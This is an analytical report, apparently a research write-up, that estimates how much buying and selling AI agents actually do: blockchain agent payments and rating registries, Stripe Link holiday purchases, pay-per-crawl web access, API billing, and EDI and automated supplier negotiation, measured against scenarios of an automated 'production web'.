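Jin and colleagues also sampled 605 wallets belonging to registered agents that offered tools for other agents to use. Of these, 445 had sent at least one transaction in 2026. More than half of the transactions were too unusual to classify. Of the others, 31% swapped one token for another, and most of the rest moved tokens or gave a program permission to move them. Some of those transfers may have paid for services, but the sample looks more like cryptocurrency trading than companies buying supplies.

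The ratings are weak evidence that anyone had used the agents. Between 98.7% and 100% of them, depending on the blockchain, came with no evidence of a payment or a completed task. Reviewers might have paid without mentioning it, so Xiong and colleagues checked whether each reviewer on Base had ever sent anyone USDC with the kind of authorization x402 uses, and found that only 6.2% had.

A few people also seem to have controlled many of the reviewers' wallets. Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's wallet to the wallet that first funded it, and flagged reviewers with a common source. The flagged reviewers made up 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base. Shared funding doesn't prove shared control, since an exchange also funds many strangers' wallets. But the largest groups gave long lists of agents the same scores with the same labels, which strangers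 would be unlikely to do. Without the flagged ratings, 86.8% of the rated agents on Base would have none.

A single rating can move an agent's average score to any target, because the registry accepts almost any number as a rating and can return a plain average. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, a new rating of (*n* + 1)*t* − *nm* moves the average to *t*. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings and an average of 99.9, so one rating of about −155,000 would bring it down to zero. Submitting a rating on Base typically cost $0.0027. The standard includes a warning against relying on a plain average and leaves it to outside services to work out which reviewers deserve trust, but Xiong and colleagues found that no such layer of services had yet developed.

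Agents also had little money to earn from a good reputation. On Base, the median agent in the payment data had received 70 cents through x402, and the mean was $16.74. These figures cover only payments to wallets registered by a single agent, because the ledger doesn't show which agent a payment was for when several share a wallet.

A few hundred ratings point to something closer to agents hiring one another. On Base, 669 ratings cited an x402 payment, and 668 of those payments went to one escrow contract, a program that holds money until a job is finished. The contract belongs to the Agent Commerce Protocol, a system from Virtuals Protocol that is separate from OpenAI and Stripe's similarly named shopping standard. A client opens a job and deposits the budget, the provider does the work, and an evaluator may inspect it before the contract releases the payment, minus fees. The client and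 provider can both be agents with different owners. But Xiong and colleagues couldn't connect the payments to particular agents, because the deposits carry no job number and the contract pays providers at different addresses from the ones in the registry. The ledger also doesn't record whether a person approved the job.

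## Consumer purchases completed by agents

Agents spent about $20 million through Link, Stripe's consumer wallet, around Black Friday 2026. x402 carried roughly the same amount in its first 16 months, excluding payments that analysts considered suspicious. Salesforce, which sells software to retailers, had forecast that AI would influence $75.8 billion of online sales in Black Friday week. Both the Link figure and the forecast appeared in news about shopping with AI agents, but the forecast is about 3,800 times larger because it covers all online sales influenced by AI, while the Link figure covers only what agents spent through that wallet.

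Suppose a woman buys a $100 coat online. If a chatbot or the shop's website recommended the coat and she paid for it herself, this is an AI-influenced sale. If an agent completed the payment, it is also an agentic checkout. When the agent finds the coat, shows her the total and pays once she approves, this is agentic checkout with human sign-off. If she had instead told the agent a week earlier to buy the coat as soon as the price fell below $80, and it did so without asking her again, the agentic checkout was also a delegated purchase. Each category is a far smaller subset of the one before it.

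### What counts as an AI-influenced sale

Salesforce expected online sales worldwide to reach $357 billion between 24 and 30 November, and AI to influence 21% of them. It extrapolated these figures for the whole retail industry from its own data, other companies' data and assumptions about the market, according to IT Masters Mag's *Cyber Week 2026* (2026).

Salesforce (2025) reported $67 billion for the same week a year earlier, counting orders that AI had "influenced" through product recommendations and customer-service chats. That broad definition would presumably include the rows of suggested products that online shops had long before language models. TechTarget (2025) pointed out at the time that little independent data supported the figure.

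Adobe, which analyses visits to US retail websites, uses a narrower measure, counting visits that start with a click on a link in an AI tool such as ChatGPT. On Cyber Monday 2026 there were 91% more of these visits than the year before, and revenue per visit was 103% higher than for other visits, according to Search Engine Journal's *Cyber Monday AI Visits Converted 72% Better Than Other Traffic* (2026). Adobe didn't publish what share of all visits or revenue came from AI tools.

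The consultancy Bain found that AI assistants supply less than 1% of visits to online shops, as Inc. Russia (2026) reports, and we can use this figure to estimate an upper limit on their share of revenue. If they supplied a full 1%, and each visit was worth 2.03 times as much as any other, they would bring in 0.01 × 2.03 / (0.01 × 2.03 + 0.99), or about 2% of revenue. EMARKETER's *Retail's AI reckoning* (2026) similarly puts "AI-driven commerce" at under $50 billion this year, or roughly 3% of US online sales.

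Counting clicks misses shoppers who ask ChatGPT for advice and then type in the shop's address. But the gap between 2 or 3% and 21% is so wide that most of Salesforce's total probably comes from shops' own recommendations and chat windows.

Claims that AI tools raise sales need similar care. Amazon credits its shopping assistant Rufus with $10 billion of extra sales a year, and the department store Macy's says people who use its assistant spend 4.75 times as much as those who don't, according to The Paypers' *Riskified report key takeaways*. But shoppers who ask an assistant about a product are probably already thinking of buying it, so the assistant may not have caused all of the extra spending. Salesforce's comparisons between retailers also vary widely. Before the holiday week, the company said brands with shopping agents were growing seven times as fast as those without. Afterwards it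 said their sales had grown 69% faster, according to The Agile Brand Guide's *The First Agentic Holiday Season* (2026).

Most consumers use AI to discover products and track deals, then click "buy" themselves, according to Andrew Lipsman, an independent analyst quoted in Marketplace's *AI agents that shop for you are changing how retail advertising works* (2026). Similarly, in Salesforce's survey, 31% of consumers had tried a personal agent, but only 8% had ever let AI buy something for them.

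AI-influenced sales are therefore a poor measure of trade by agents, but they have some bearing on the worry in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people's wishes will have less and less effect on what companies produce. In a survey for PYMNTS's *Black Friday 2026* (2026), 57% of Black Friday buyers had used AI for at least some purchases, and 48% of those who used it said it decided or strongly influenced which store they bought from. But search rankings and advertising have steered shoppers for decades, and these buyers still spent their own money on things they wanted.

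### $20 million through Link

Reports differ on which days the Link total covers. The New York Times' *Who Used A.I. Agents to Shop Over Black Friday?* (2026) gives the period as "the busiest shopping week of the year", while ENTER.CO's summary of that article (2026) gives it as the four days from Black Friday to Cyber Monday. The total is usually compared with the $40 billion that Stripe processed a year earlier, and that figure does cover four days, according to FF News' *Businesses on Stripe Processed More Than $40 Billion*.

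If the $20 million also covers four days, it equals 0.05% of the earlier total. If it covers seven days and agents spent evenly across them, the four-day share is about 0.03%. Stripe's total was presumably higher in 2026 than in 2025, which would lower the share further. But Stripe's economist Ernie Tedeschi noted that Link handles only part of the agent transactions on Stripe, so counting all of them would raise the share. Even with these corrections, the share is probably still small.

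The amount is small for Stripe but large compared with agent payments on blockchains. Whichever period is right, agents spent more through Link in two average days than the $3.7 million that Allium counted on blockchains in the whole third quarter. They also made far fewer purchases. The fraud-prevention company Forter found that agents' orders averaged $221, compared with $98 when people shopped directly. If Link's orders were about the same size, $20 million would pay for about 90,000 purchases, while Allium counted 68.3 million payments.

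Meta's agent Muse, one of several that can pay through Link, had more than 10 million active users in November. Even if Muse had made all 90,000 purchases, each for a different user, fewer than 1% of its users would have bought anything this way.

Nearly all of this money counts as agentic checkout with human sign-off, because Link had customers approve each purchase. The main exception might be purchases the shopping agent Instinct made with money that some users had deposited for it.

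### What people buy through agents

Inc. Russia reports that in one week in mid-November, flights, hotels and other travel made up over 40% of agents' spending through Link. Goods made up about a third and everything else about a quarter. Travel suits agents fairly well because comparing flights is tedious and one booking can cost hundreds of dollars. Travel's large share may also help explain why agents' orders are larger than average.

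On Black Friday, retail's share of spending was twice its October average, according to iProUP's *Récord de compras con agentes de IA en Black Friday* (2026). A reasonable guess is that goods made up between a third and two-thirds of the $20 million, or about $7 million to $13 million.

More than half of the people who bought something through an agent did so again, usually in the same category. Tedeschi took this as a sign that customers were satisfied. Repeat purchases are better evidence of satisfaction than first purchases, many of which may come from curiosity, but people who try a new payment method in its first months are also the most likely to keep using it.

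Shopify's software runs millions of online shops. Its *Entrepreneurship in Action* (2026) reports that electronics, home and garden products, and sporting goods did better in sales through AI tools than in other online channels. But Shopify counts orders from "AI channels", which may include orders that an agent did not pay for.

### How small the agents' share is

Other companies also put agents' share of purchases below 1%, but their figures differ by a factor of more than a thousand. EMARKETER's figure is based on a forecast in Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026) that agents will complete $1.44 billion of US online retail sales from start to finish in 2026. The percentage in the table is that amount divided by the US total implied by EMARKETER's other estimate, that $50 billion is about 3% of the total.

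| Who measured | What the total includes | Agents' share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripe | All its payments from Black Friday to Cyber Monday 2025, set against Link in 2026 | About 0.05% of value | ENTER.CO and FF News |
| Accertify | Purchases at the retailers it studied around Black Friday | Well below 1% of purchases | COINTURK |
| Bain | Online shopping worldwide | 0.4% of transactions, 0.2% of value | iProUP |
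| EMARKETER | US online retail in 2026, a forecast | About 0.09% of value | Digiday |
| Uber | About 320 million rides and orders in the last week of October | Roughly 500 orders, or 0.00016% | Inc. Russia |

Accertify, a fraud-prevention company, found orders placed by agents at 55% of the retailers it studied. Its chief executive, Greg Dukat, described adoption as broad but shallow. That would fit many retailers each having a few agent orders, since a retailer with one agent order in a million would still count toward the 55%.

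Bain's figures are hard to reconcile with some of the others. If agents make 0.4% of transactions and 0.2% of spending, their average purchase is half the overall average, but Forter found that it was more than twice the average. Bain's 0.2% would also be about $714 million of the $357 billion that Salesforce expected people to spend online worldwide in the holiday week, or 36 times what agents spent through Link. Bain may count many agents that pay in other ways, or it may define an agent's purchase more loosely.

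Uber's figure of one order in 640,000 is probably so low because ordering a ride takes only a few taps, so an agent saves the customer little effort. Uber might also miss agents that operate a customer's account just as the customer would.

Salesforce's survey found that 8% of consumers had let AI buy for them, which is compatible with these lower shares. If 8% of shoppers had each used an agent for one of their last 50 online orders, agents would have made 0.16% of all the orders.

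### Fast growth from almost nothing

Daily spending by agents through Link grew almost 80-fold between early September and mid-November, based on a seven-day average. Stripe didn't publish the dollar amounts, but we can estimate them from the $20 million holiday total. Split evenly, that is $5 million a day over four days or $2.9 million over seven. Spending on Black Friday was about double that of the Friday before, so the mid-November average may have been half the holiday level, or $1.4 million to $2.5 million a day. Dividing by 80 gives roughly $20,000 to $30,000 a day in early September, which is only about a hundred orders at Forter's average order size.

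Growth had also slowed by mid-November. Spending had only doubled in the latest month, so it must have grown about 40-fold in the six weeks or so before that. Doubling every month would still multiply spending by about 4,000 in a year, but that pace almost certainly won't last.

Link spending reached a record on Black Friday, 36% above the previous peak two days earlier. Compared with the Friday before, spending rose 95%, the number of purchases 71% and the number of users 49%. A third of that day's buyers were using an agent to buy for the first time.

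Eric Seufert, an analyst at Mobile Dev Memo, thought the increase was weak for such a busy day, COINTURK reports. According to Adobe, Americans spent $3.8 billion online on the earlier Friday and $13.1 billion on Black Friday, an increase of 245%. Agents' share of online spending therefore seems to have fallen by more than 40%, even as they set a record. Travel makes up a large share of Link's spending, which could partly explain the drop, because people don't book most of their flights on Black Friday. But the drop also suggests that many people who use agents went back to shopping without them when they bought gifts.

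Forter reported that agents placed 115 times as many orders between Thanksgiving and the following Sunday as they had a year earlier. If they placed 0.5% of the orders in Forter's network this year, they would have placed about 0.004% last year. The number of agent orders had already grown rapidly by last year. Forter (2025) reported in December that "agentic activity" had risen 2,107% over 180 days, though this could include agents that only visited a site.

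Orders from AI channels on Shopify rose 6.6-fold from the previous year, while visits from AI tools rose 5.8-fold. Shopify didn't say how many orders there were in either year, only that its merchants' total sales were $18.1 billion. A few weeks earlier, its president, Harley Finkelstein, told investors that shopping agents were selling 3.3 times as much as on the previous Black Friday, according to Digiday. He didn't give a baseline sales figure either.

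People in the industry disagree about whether the growth is impressive. Brian Stempeck, co-founder of a company that tracks how brands appear in AI models' answers, called it "definitely disappointing". Tedeschi replied, in effect, that agents had been shopping for only three months. EMARKETER's forecast is closer to Stempeck's view, with US sales through agents growing only 10.6% in 2027. That looks too low for a market that had just grown 80-fold in ten weeks on one of its main wallets, unless established services make up most of EMARKETER's $1.44 billion.

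### From Instant Checkout to the ChatGPT wallet

OpenAI has changed its approach to shopping since Instant Checkout opened with Etsy sellers in 2025. Modern Retail's *Why 2025 was Shopify’s best year yet* (2025) described a partnership with Shopify that was meant to let many more merchants sell inside ChatGPT. CNA's *Shopify issues upbeat quarterly forecasts, $2 billion stock buyback plan* (February 2026) still described the partnership as a way to buy directly through ChatGPT.

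Some retailers kept the payment step from the start. Target announced in November 2025 that people could browse its products in ChatGPT but had to pay at Target. By the end of November 2026, Shopify's merchants had ended up with a similar arrangement, in which their products appeared in ChatGPT but customers paid in the merchant's own shop, according to *Shopify-Aktie* (2026).

In mid-November 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT wallet, which lets an agent pay through the existing checkout on a retailer's website, much as it does with Link. Instant Checkout had required retailers to connect their systems to the chat.

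Fraud is one plausible reason for the change. Shops decide whether to accept an order partly by looking at the customer's details and behavior on the site. When the fraud-prevention company Riskified tested Instant Checkout, it found that 34% of the data that models like its own normally use was missing, and that shops approved orders they should have declined. Riskified sells a remedy for this problem, so it had a commercial interest in finding it. Retailers also want to learn about their customers, and they learn less when the whole purchase happens on someone else's platform.

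However, some companies are still introducing checkout inside a chat. Google has begun to offer it in Canada through its Gemini assistant and the AI Mode of its search engine. Stripe has announced a partnership that will let businesses sell in both, with the sports retailer JD Sports among the first.

### Why large sales through agents still wouldn't make a production web

Nobody seems to have published a total for delegated consumer purchases. Finkelstein said the third quarter of 2026 was the first time Shopify had seen shoppers try "delegated purchasing through personal agents". Walmart lets customers cap an agent's spending at $50, $100 or $200, which would make delegation safer, but customers can set a cap and still approve every order. Approval is still useful because shopping agents failed in about 43% of runs in a Visa test, often by buying something that didn't meet the customer's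 requirements, according to NDTV Profit's *Black Friday’s AI Paradox?*.

Adobe expected online purchases in the United States from Thanksgiving to Cyber Monday to total about $48 billion, according to WHDH's *Cyber Monday on track to set online spending record*. Suppose agents had completed all of these purchases. If shoppers had approved each one, none of it would have been agent-to-agent trade. If shoppers had delegated every purchase, there would have been far less human approval, but the agents would still have been buying things people wanted from shops, and in most cases a person or a fixed rule at the shop would have set the price.

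Such sales wouldn't raise closure either, because the woman buying the $100 coat is a customer outside the group, whether she or her agent completes the purchase. We can't tell from her purchase whether the coat factory gets its cloth from an automated mill, or whether anyone at the factory approves the order. Critch's companies sell people large quantities of cheap goods, but so do ordinary companies with human managers.

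Consumer shopping could still produce some agent-to-agent transactions. Retailers already have their own assistants, such as Amazon's Rufus and Walmart's Sparky, although for now the customer approves the final purchase. Katherine Black, a retail consultant at Kearney, told Marketplace that advertising to agents might become more like bidding, with sellers competing to offer the lowest price.

For example, a shopper could tell her agent to buy a particular coat for no more than $90. The agent asks five shops that list the coat at $100 for a lower price. One shop lets its own agent discount by up to 15%, and that agent checks how many coats are left and offers $88. If the shopper's agent accepts and no person approves the deal on either side, this is an agent-to-agent transaction. If the shop instead used a script that gives 12% off to anyone who asks, the price would be the same, but this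 would be a delegated purchase from an ordinary automated shop. That is much closer to the ad auctions that have run for years.

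## Metered access to web content and APIs

Before an agent buys a coat, it may read pages from dozens of shops, query a search service and call a language model hundreds of times. The pages are usually free, and the agent's owner pays for the searches and model calls by invoice. Since 2025, some website owners have tried to charge bots, typically a cent or less a page.

### How a website charges a crawler

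A crawler is a program that fetches web pages automatically, whether to build a search index, train a model or answer somebody's question. Cloudflare carries the traffic of many websites, so it can block crawlers before they reach those sites. Cloudflare's *Introducing pay per crawl* (2025) describes a system that charges crawlers instead of blocking them. A purchase has five steps, shown here for a site whose owner has set a price of one cent.

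1. Identification: the crawler's operator registers with Cloudflare and publishes a cryptographic key. The crawler signs every request with the matching secret key, so no other bot can pass itself off as that crawler.
2. Price: the crawler asks for a page. Cloudflare replies with code 402 and the price, one cent.
3. Agreement: the crawler repeats the request and adds a line accepting exactly one cent. It could also have stated a maximum in its first request. A crawler that offers up to two cents still pays only one.
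4. Delivery: Cloudflare sends the page along with a note of the charge.
5. Billing: Cloudflare adds up the charges, bills the operator and passes the earnings to the publisher.

Cloudflare's pay per crawl exchanges messages in a similar way to x402, but it uses no wallet or blockchain. The crawler's operator pays later, through an account in its own name. Cloudflare therefore knows who bought what, which the public x402 records don't show. But its records are private, and counts of agent payments on blockchains leave out pay per crawl.

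Neither side's software decides much. The publisher sets one price for the whole site and can let some crawlers in free or block them. The crawler's operator sets the most it will pay. Charging a crawler that has no billing account with Cloudflare has the same effect as blocking it. Many crawlers also only follow fixed rules, so some of these purchases wouldn't involve an agent.

Metered access works only if bots identify themselves, because a site can't charge a bot it mistakes for a person. According to TollBit's *State of the Bots* (2025), newer AI browsers look like ordinary Chrome users in a site's logs, load the ads and solve the puzzles meant to keep bots out.

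### TollBit and Really Simple Licensing

Like Cloudflare, TollBit sits between the bot and the page. It sells publishers a paywall for bots and agents, and it offers licensed access for AI systems that look up pages while answering a question.

Really Simple Licensing (RSL) is a standard format for websites to state their terms to bots. Reddit, Yahoo, Medium and others launched it in September 2025, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Licensing Comparison* (2025). Websites have long used a file called robots.txt to tell bots which pages they may fetch, but that file can only allow or refuse access. RSL lets websites also set a price and conditions.

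In one example from the RSL Technical Steering Committee's *Really Simple Licensing (RSL) 1.0 Specification* (2025), a publisher asks for 1.5 cents per crawl. Publishers can also charge by subscription, each time a page helps produce an AI answer, or each time a company trains a model on it. They can let search engines list their pages while forbidding any use by AI. The terms can require payment through x402 or send the AI company to a contact form so that people can negotiate.

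The parts of RSL that check for a licence are optional. A crawler that ignores the terms breaks the site's conditions of use, which may give the publisher a legal claim. But the crawler still gets the page, unless the site also has a paywall like Cloudflare's or TollBit's.

Charging for pages may also keep out people publishers never meant to charge. Creative Commons' *Pay to Crawl Issue Brief Nov 2025* (2025) warns that the practice could obstruct researchers, educators and nonprofits. RSL lets publishers set separate terms for educational and non-commercial users, but doesn't require them to.

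### Refusals, payments and earnings

Refusals are the easiest part of metered access to count. Cloudflare blocked 416 billion requests from AI bots between 1 July 2025 and its chief executive Matthew Prince's interview with WIRED, according to Briefly's *Cloudflare Has Blocked 416 Billion AI Bot Requests Since July 1*. At pay per crawl's minimum price of a tenth of a cent, these requests would have brought in $416 million, but most of the blocked bots would probably not have paid, since their operators could fetch other pages or do without. Refusals have probably risen since, because Cloudflare planned to block AI training bots from pages with ads by default from 15 September 2026, according to Constantin (2026), *Cloudflare gives AI crawlers a September deadline to pay up*.

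Cloudflare has disclosed much less about payments. A year after pay per crawl launched, the company published a long review of the market, *Content Independence Day, one year on* (Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear). It does not include the number of requests that crawlers paid for or the amount that publishers earned. It does report that, among crawlers whose purpose Cloudflare can identify, 52% of requests in June 2026 were for training AI models, up from 22% in spring 2025. So even if every crawler paid, about half of the purchases would be bulk collection for training, and few of those would be made by an agent working on a task.

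Prince told investors that Cloudflare earned its first revenue from products of this kind in the third quarter of 2026. He gave no amount, and the company's results don't separate it from total revenue of $782.5 million, according to Search Engine Journal's *Cloudflare CEO Likens AI Agent Optimization To A New Version Of SEO*. In his main example, OpenAI pays Cloudflare for hints about which pages have changed, rather than for the pages themselves, so its crawler doesn't have to keep fetching a restaurant's menu to check for new prices. The contract is between OpenAI and Cloudflare, and the publisher isn't the seller.

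The sections on scraping, referral traffic and bots that bypass robots.txt in TollBit's *State of the Bots* for the first half of 2026 cover visits rather than payments. Publishers want to charge for bot visits because they bring in few readers. European publishers received about one human reader from AI applications for every 179 visits by AI bots, according to Explica's *AI Bot Scraping Is Becoming a Bigger Problem for European Publishers*. At a tenth of a cent each, those 179 visits would earn 17.9 cents. The publisher in the earlier ad auction example earned 0.425 cents for one ad, so a reader who saw ten ads would earn it only about 4 cents.

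In *I Made My Website Charge AI Agents A Penny Per Page*, a Search Engine Journal writer describes using x402 to charge AI agents one cent per page on his own site. Five payments went through on the morning of 15 September 2026, all in test tokens with no value. They all came from his own agents, and the site had no outside customers.

### Licences and payments for use

The largest payments to publishers come from negotiated licences. Rijo (2026), in *Prebid maps 4 AI payment models for publishers, from $0.001 a page*, reports direct deals worth up to $50 million a year, mostly for the largest publishing groups. A publisher charging a tenth of a cent per page would have to sell 50 billion pages a year to earn $50 million.

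Weiss and colleagues counted more than 50 licensing agreements between publishers and AI companies since 2023. People negotiate these agreements, so they don't count as machine purchasing, even if the AI company's crawlers then fetch millions of pages under them. Adding the licence fees to per-request payments would make trade by machines look far larger than it is.

Cloudflare is moving away from charging per page. In September 2026 it opened a trial of Pay Per Use, which replaces pay per crawl, according to AdExchanger's *Making AI Pay Its Way, With Cloudflare*. An AI company makes an offer, and the publisher accepts or rejects it. The AI company then reports when it uses the publisher's content, and Cloudflare handles billing and payouts, as Cloudflare's *Pay Per Use* (2026) explains. Cloudflare had found that crawls were a poor measure of value, because a bot might fetch a page once and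 use it in thousands of answers, or fetch it repeatedly and never use it.

Google and Microsoft have also avoided a price per visit. Search Engine Journal's *Google's AI Payment Pilot Vs. Cloudflare & Microsoft Models* describes a trial in which Google pays when it judges that a page "contributes significantly" to an AI answer. Participating publishers see a monthly total but not how Google calculated it. Microsoft runs a marketplace where publishers set licensing terms and receive payments based on use, though Microsoft didn't specify the unit of use in its announcement.

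These schemes may well pay publishers better, but they leave less for machines to decide. Under pay per crawl, the crawler's software accepts or refuses a price before it gets the page, while under Pay Per Use, two companies agree on terms and software only reports how the content was used. Radio stations similarly report the songs they have played so that musicians can collect royalties.

### API calls billed to an account

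Many services that agents use, such as language models and cloud computing, already charge by use without quoting a price each time. A person at the company that runs the agent opens an account, accepts the price list and receives an access key, a secret code that identifies the account. The agent sends the key with each call, the provider counts the calls, and the company pays an invoice.

Sellers that accept x402 often offer this arrangement too. All the developer tools Levine looked at take cards, so a company that uses one of these tools every day has little reason to change how it pays.

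Suppose a company asks its agent to find and compare 250 suppliers of cardboard packaging, and the agent makes 2,000 paid calls.

| What the agent calls | Calls | Price per call | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A language model | 1,200 | 2.1 cents | $25.20 |
| A service that collects web pages | 500 | 1 cent | $5.00 |
| A search service | 250 | 0.5 cents | $1.25 |
| A rented computer that runs short programs | 50 | 2 cents | $1.00 |
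| Total | 2,000 | 1.6 cents on average | $32.45 |

The price for collecting pages is Firecrawl's, and the other prices are assumptions. Language model providers charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word. The example assumes that in each call the model reads 8,000 tokens at $2 per million (1.6 cents) and writes 500 tokens at $10 per million (0.5 cents), for a total of 2.1 cents.

Nobody approves any of the 2,000 calls, because it wouldn't be worth the expense. If an employee on $30 an hour spent five seconds approving each one, it would take almost three hours and cost about $83, more than twice the price of the calls. In Critch's story, boards stop reviewing decisions because competitors move faster, but these individual purchases were never reviewed in the first place.

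People control the account. Someone signed the contracts, can cancel the keys and can usually set a monthly limit. The calls are therefore delegated purchases, like the forecasts an agent buys from a funded wallet.

If the company ran 1,000 such tasks a month, its agent would make 2 million delegated purchases costing $32,450, but the company's bank might record only four payments, one to each provider. Over three months, 38 such companies would spend as much as the total value of the agent payments that Allium counted on blockchains in the third quarter of 2026. About 11 such companies would make as many purchases as Allium counted payments.

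Spending is a better basis for comparison than the number of purchases, which depends on how the provider bills. But companies rarely publish how much of their API spending comes from agents.

An AI developer's run-rate revenue, usually the latest month's sales multiplied by twelve, is an upper limit on what agents could be spending on its models. Agents must be spending less than that, because the revenue also includes chat subscriptions and API calls that people trigger by typing questions into apps.

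Suppose a developer's revenue runs at $10 billion a year, a level the largest developers have passed. If half of it came from API calls, and agents working without a person accounted for a fifth of that half, those agents would be spending $1 billion a year. Both shares are guesses and could easily be far off. But agent payments on blockchains ran at only about $15 million a year in the third quarter, so agents would match them by contributing just 0.15% of this one developer's revenue.

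### What protocol payments miss

Payments through x402 and similar protocols are almost certainly a small part of what agents buy, as OKX Ventures also thought. Low volumes on these protocols show that agents rarely pay this way, but don't measure how much agents buy overall.

Protocol data measure fairly well how often software buys from sellers where it has no account. This could matter for the production web, since companies that trade freely with one another need to be able to take on new suppliers quickly. But protocol payments could also rise because existing customers change how they pay.

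Cloudflare's Monetization Gateway could produce such a rise. According to *Announcing the Monetization Gateway* (Lohe, 2026), it lets website owners charge for pages, datasets and APIs, with payment in stablecoins through x402. Cloudflare's *Monetization Gateway beta* (2026) lists the first sellers, including the search company Ceramic.ai and Cloudflare's own AI Gateway, which charges for language model use. If the packaging company paid for its 1,200 model calls through this system instead of by invoice, x402 volume would grow by $25.20 per task even though the agent's purchases stayed the same.

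Billing by account can also hide supply chains. Ceramic.ai charges agents for its services and pays participating websites when their content appears in its search results. One agent's query can therefore trigger two payments, one to Ceramic.ai and one from Ceramic.ai to a publisher, without a person approving either. StableEnrich, a service from Merit Systems, combines data from Google Maps, Whitepages and other providers and sells it to sales teams' agents for pennies per request. If Ceramic.ai and StableEnrich pay their suppliers by invoice, x402 records show only the agents' payments and understate how connected the two sellers are to other businesses.

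### A seller that decides and a separate budget

When an agent pays to use another company's language model, that model only does the work. People set the price, as they do for the one-cent weather forecast, and no agent decides for the seller whether to take the job. The sale is therefore not a trade between two agents, even though there is a model on each side.

Prince expects prices to become more flexible. He told investors that a site might charge an agent less if the agent disclosed the purpose of its visit. A travel site, for example, might give free access to an agent that said it was planning a holiday in Hawaii for a family of four, because the site could use that information for advertising. Cloudflare could build most of this with fixed discounts, without an agent making decisions for the seller.

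The buyer's agent also usually has no budget of its own. It spends from the company's account, and any savings stay there. If it finished the packaging study for $20 instead of $32.45, it couldn't put the difference toward a better search service for the next job. In August 2026, Cloudflare announced wallets that would let people allocate money to each agent within set limits, but by mid-September customers could only reserve a name. Purchases from such a wallet would still be delegated, though the agent would have to choose what to spend its money on.

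In another of Prince's examples, an agent reads the menus of 1,000 restaurants to choose one for dinner. If the menus are free, the agent has little reason to read fewer. The search would cost $1 at a tenth of a cent per menu and $10 at one cent. An agent with $60 for the whole evening would then have to judge which menus were worth paying for. Restaurants that wanted the booking would have a reason to keep their menus free.

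## Automated purchasing and supplier negotiation in companies

Companies' computers were ordering steel, car parts and groceries from one another long before agents could buy web pages. This trade is closer to Critch's production web than shopping is, because both sides are companies and the goods include supplies that factories need to keep running. By 2026, software routinely placed repeat orders without human sign-off, on terms that people had agreed. Software that negotiated the terms was much rarer, and in the documented cases it negotiated with a person.

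### An automatic reorder

Electronic data interchange (EDI) lets companies' computers exchange orders, invoices and other documents in a standard format, so nobody has to retype them. EDI is older than the web. Many US companies use a standard called X12, which gives each kind of document a number.

Suppose a pump factory uses 400 bearings a day. The supplier needs five days to deliver, and the factory wants 800 bearings to spare in case a truck is late. When the stock falls to 400 × 5 + 800 = 2,800, the factory's inventory system therefore orders 6,000 more at $3 each, a price from a contract that people signed in January. The two companies' computers then exchange these messages.

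| Message | X12 number | Sender | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase order | 850 | Factory | 6,000 bearings at $3, delivery in five days |
| Acknowledgement | 855 | Supplier | Accepts the quantity, price and date |
| Shipment notice | 856 | Supplier | 12 pallets of 500 bearings, with their barcodes |
| Invoice | 810 | Supplier | $18,000, due in 30 days |
| Payment advice | 820 | Factory | $18,000, with the invoice number |

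A worker scans the pallets when they arrive. The factory's accounting software then compares the order, the delivery record and the invoice. If all three agree, it schedules the payment. If the invoice lists $3.20, or only 5,500 bearings arrived, it holds the payment until an employee investigates.

An $18,000 purchase can go through this way without anyone approving it. But the system is a script rather than an agent. It can't look for a cheaper supplier or ask for a discount, and if the pumps stopped selling, it would keep ordering bearings for as long as the factory kept making pumps. Some companies have an employee release each order before it goes out, but the supplier receives the same message either way.

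### What the official figures cover

US manufacturers shipped $3.89 trillion of goods ordered electronically in 2019, or 67.8% of everything they shipped, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *E-Stats 2019* (2021). That was almost seven times the value of online retail sales. Transport equipment makers had the highest share, at 81.8%, followed by drinks and tobacco makers.

This is far too broad to measure automatic ordering, because the U.S. Census Bureau counts any order that a customer places or negotiates online, including one emailed by a purchasing manager. It also counts shipments between plants of the same company, which aren't trade between separate owners. EDI carried $188 billion, or 88%, of US merchant wholesalers' electronic sales in 2000, according to Net Solutions' *How much of B2B commerce is digital?*, a software company's review of government statistics. Wholesalers' answers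 in the Census Bureau's 2010 *E-Stats* indicated that electronic trade between businesses still relied mainly on EDI.

European figures cover more kinds of business. In the UK, non-financial businesses with at least ten employees sold £334 billion through EDI in 2019, about half of their electronic sales. Net Solutions reports that EDI-type sales brought in 11% of EU companies' turnover in the 2024 data, compared with 8% for websites and apps. Only 5.8% of EU enterprises took such orders in 2022, according to Eurostat's *E-commerce statistics* (2024), so the typical EDI seller is probably large.

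These figures don't show which orders a person approved. But if software alone placed only a tenth of the UK's EDI orders by value, that would be over £33 billion a year, nearly 3,000 times the rate at which agents were paying on blockchains in the third quarter of 2026.

Electronic ordering's share of US manufacturers' shipments has also stopped growing. It rose from 18.4% in 2000 to 46.4% in 2010, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *E-Stats* reports for those years. In 2023 it was 67.6%, almost the same as in 2019. EDI's share of EU turnover was already 12% in 2014, according to The Paypers.

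EDI is used in the physical sectors that Critch's story requires, where x402 is so far hardly used. Closure is harder to judge. Suppose a brake maker spends $100 million a year: $50 million on steel and parts from companies that also order by EDI, $35 million on pay and $15 million on everything else. Half of its spending stays among companies that order by EDI. Without pay, the share would be 77%, but pay has to count because a production web needs no employees, while these companies have automated their ordering and still depend on people to do most of the work.

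### Walmart's negotiation software

Martin Rand co-founded Pactum to automate the bargaining before an order. Its software negotiates contracts through a chat window. Fortune (2021) named Walmart and the electrical distributor Wesco as clients and reported a trial at the shipping company Maersk.

Large companies' main suppliers typically make up about 20% of all their suppliers but receive 80% of the purchasing budget, according to *Procurement in the Age of Automation*, a 2023 study in MIT Sloan Management Review. The rest usually get standard take-it-or-leave-it terms, because a buyer's time would cost more than a better deal would save. This left room for software to negotiate with them. Walmart first used its chatbot to renegotiate contracts with small suppliers in one country, then extended it to medium-sized suppliers and more countries.

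Walmart's managers and buyers chose the suppliers and decided in advance which trade-offs were acceptable. For example, they might pay sooner in exchange for a discount, or promise 60 days' notice before ending a contract. The chatbot then presented the options to a person at the supplier, without the buyer's involvement. MIT Sloan Management Review describes the results as deterministic, meaning that the software could only produce deals its owners had allowed for. This early chatbot was closer to a script than to an agent.

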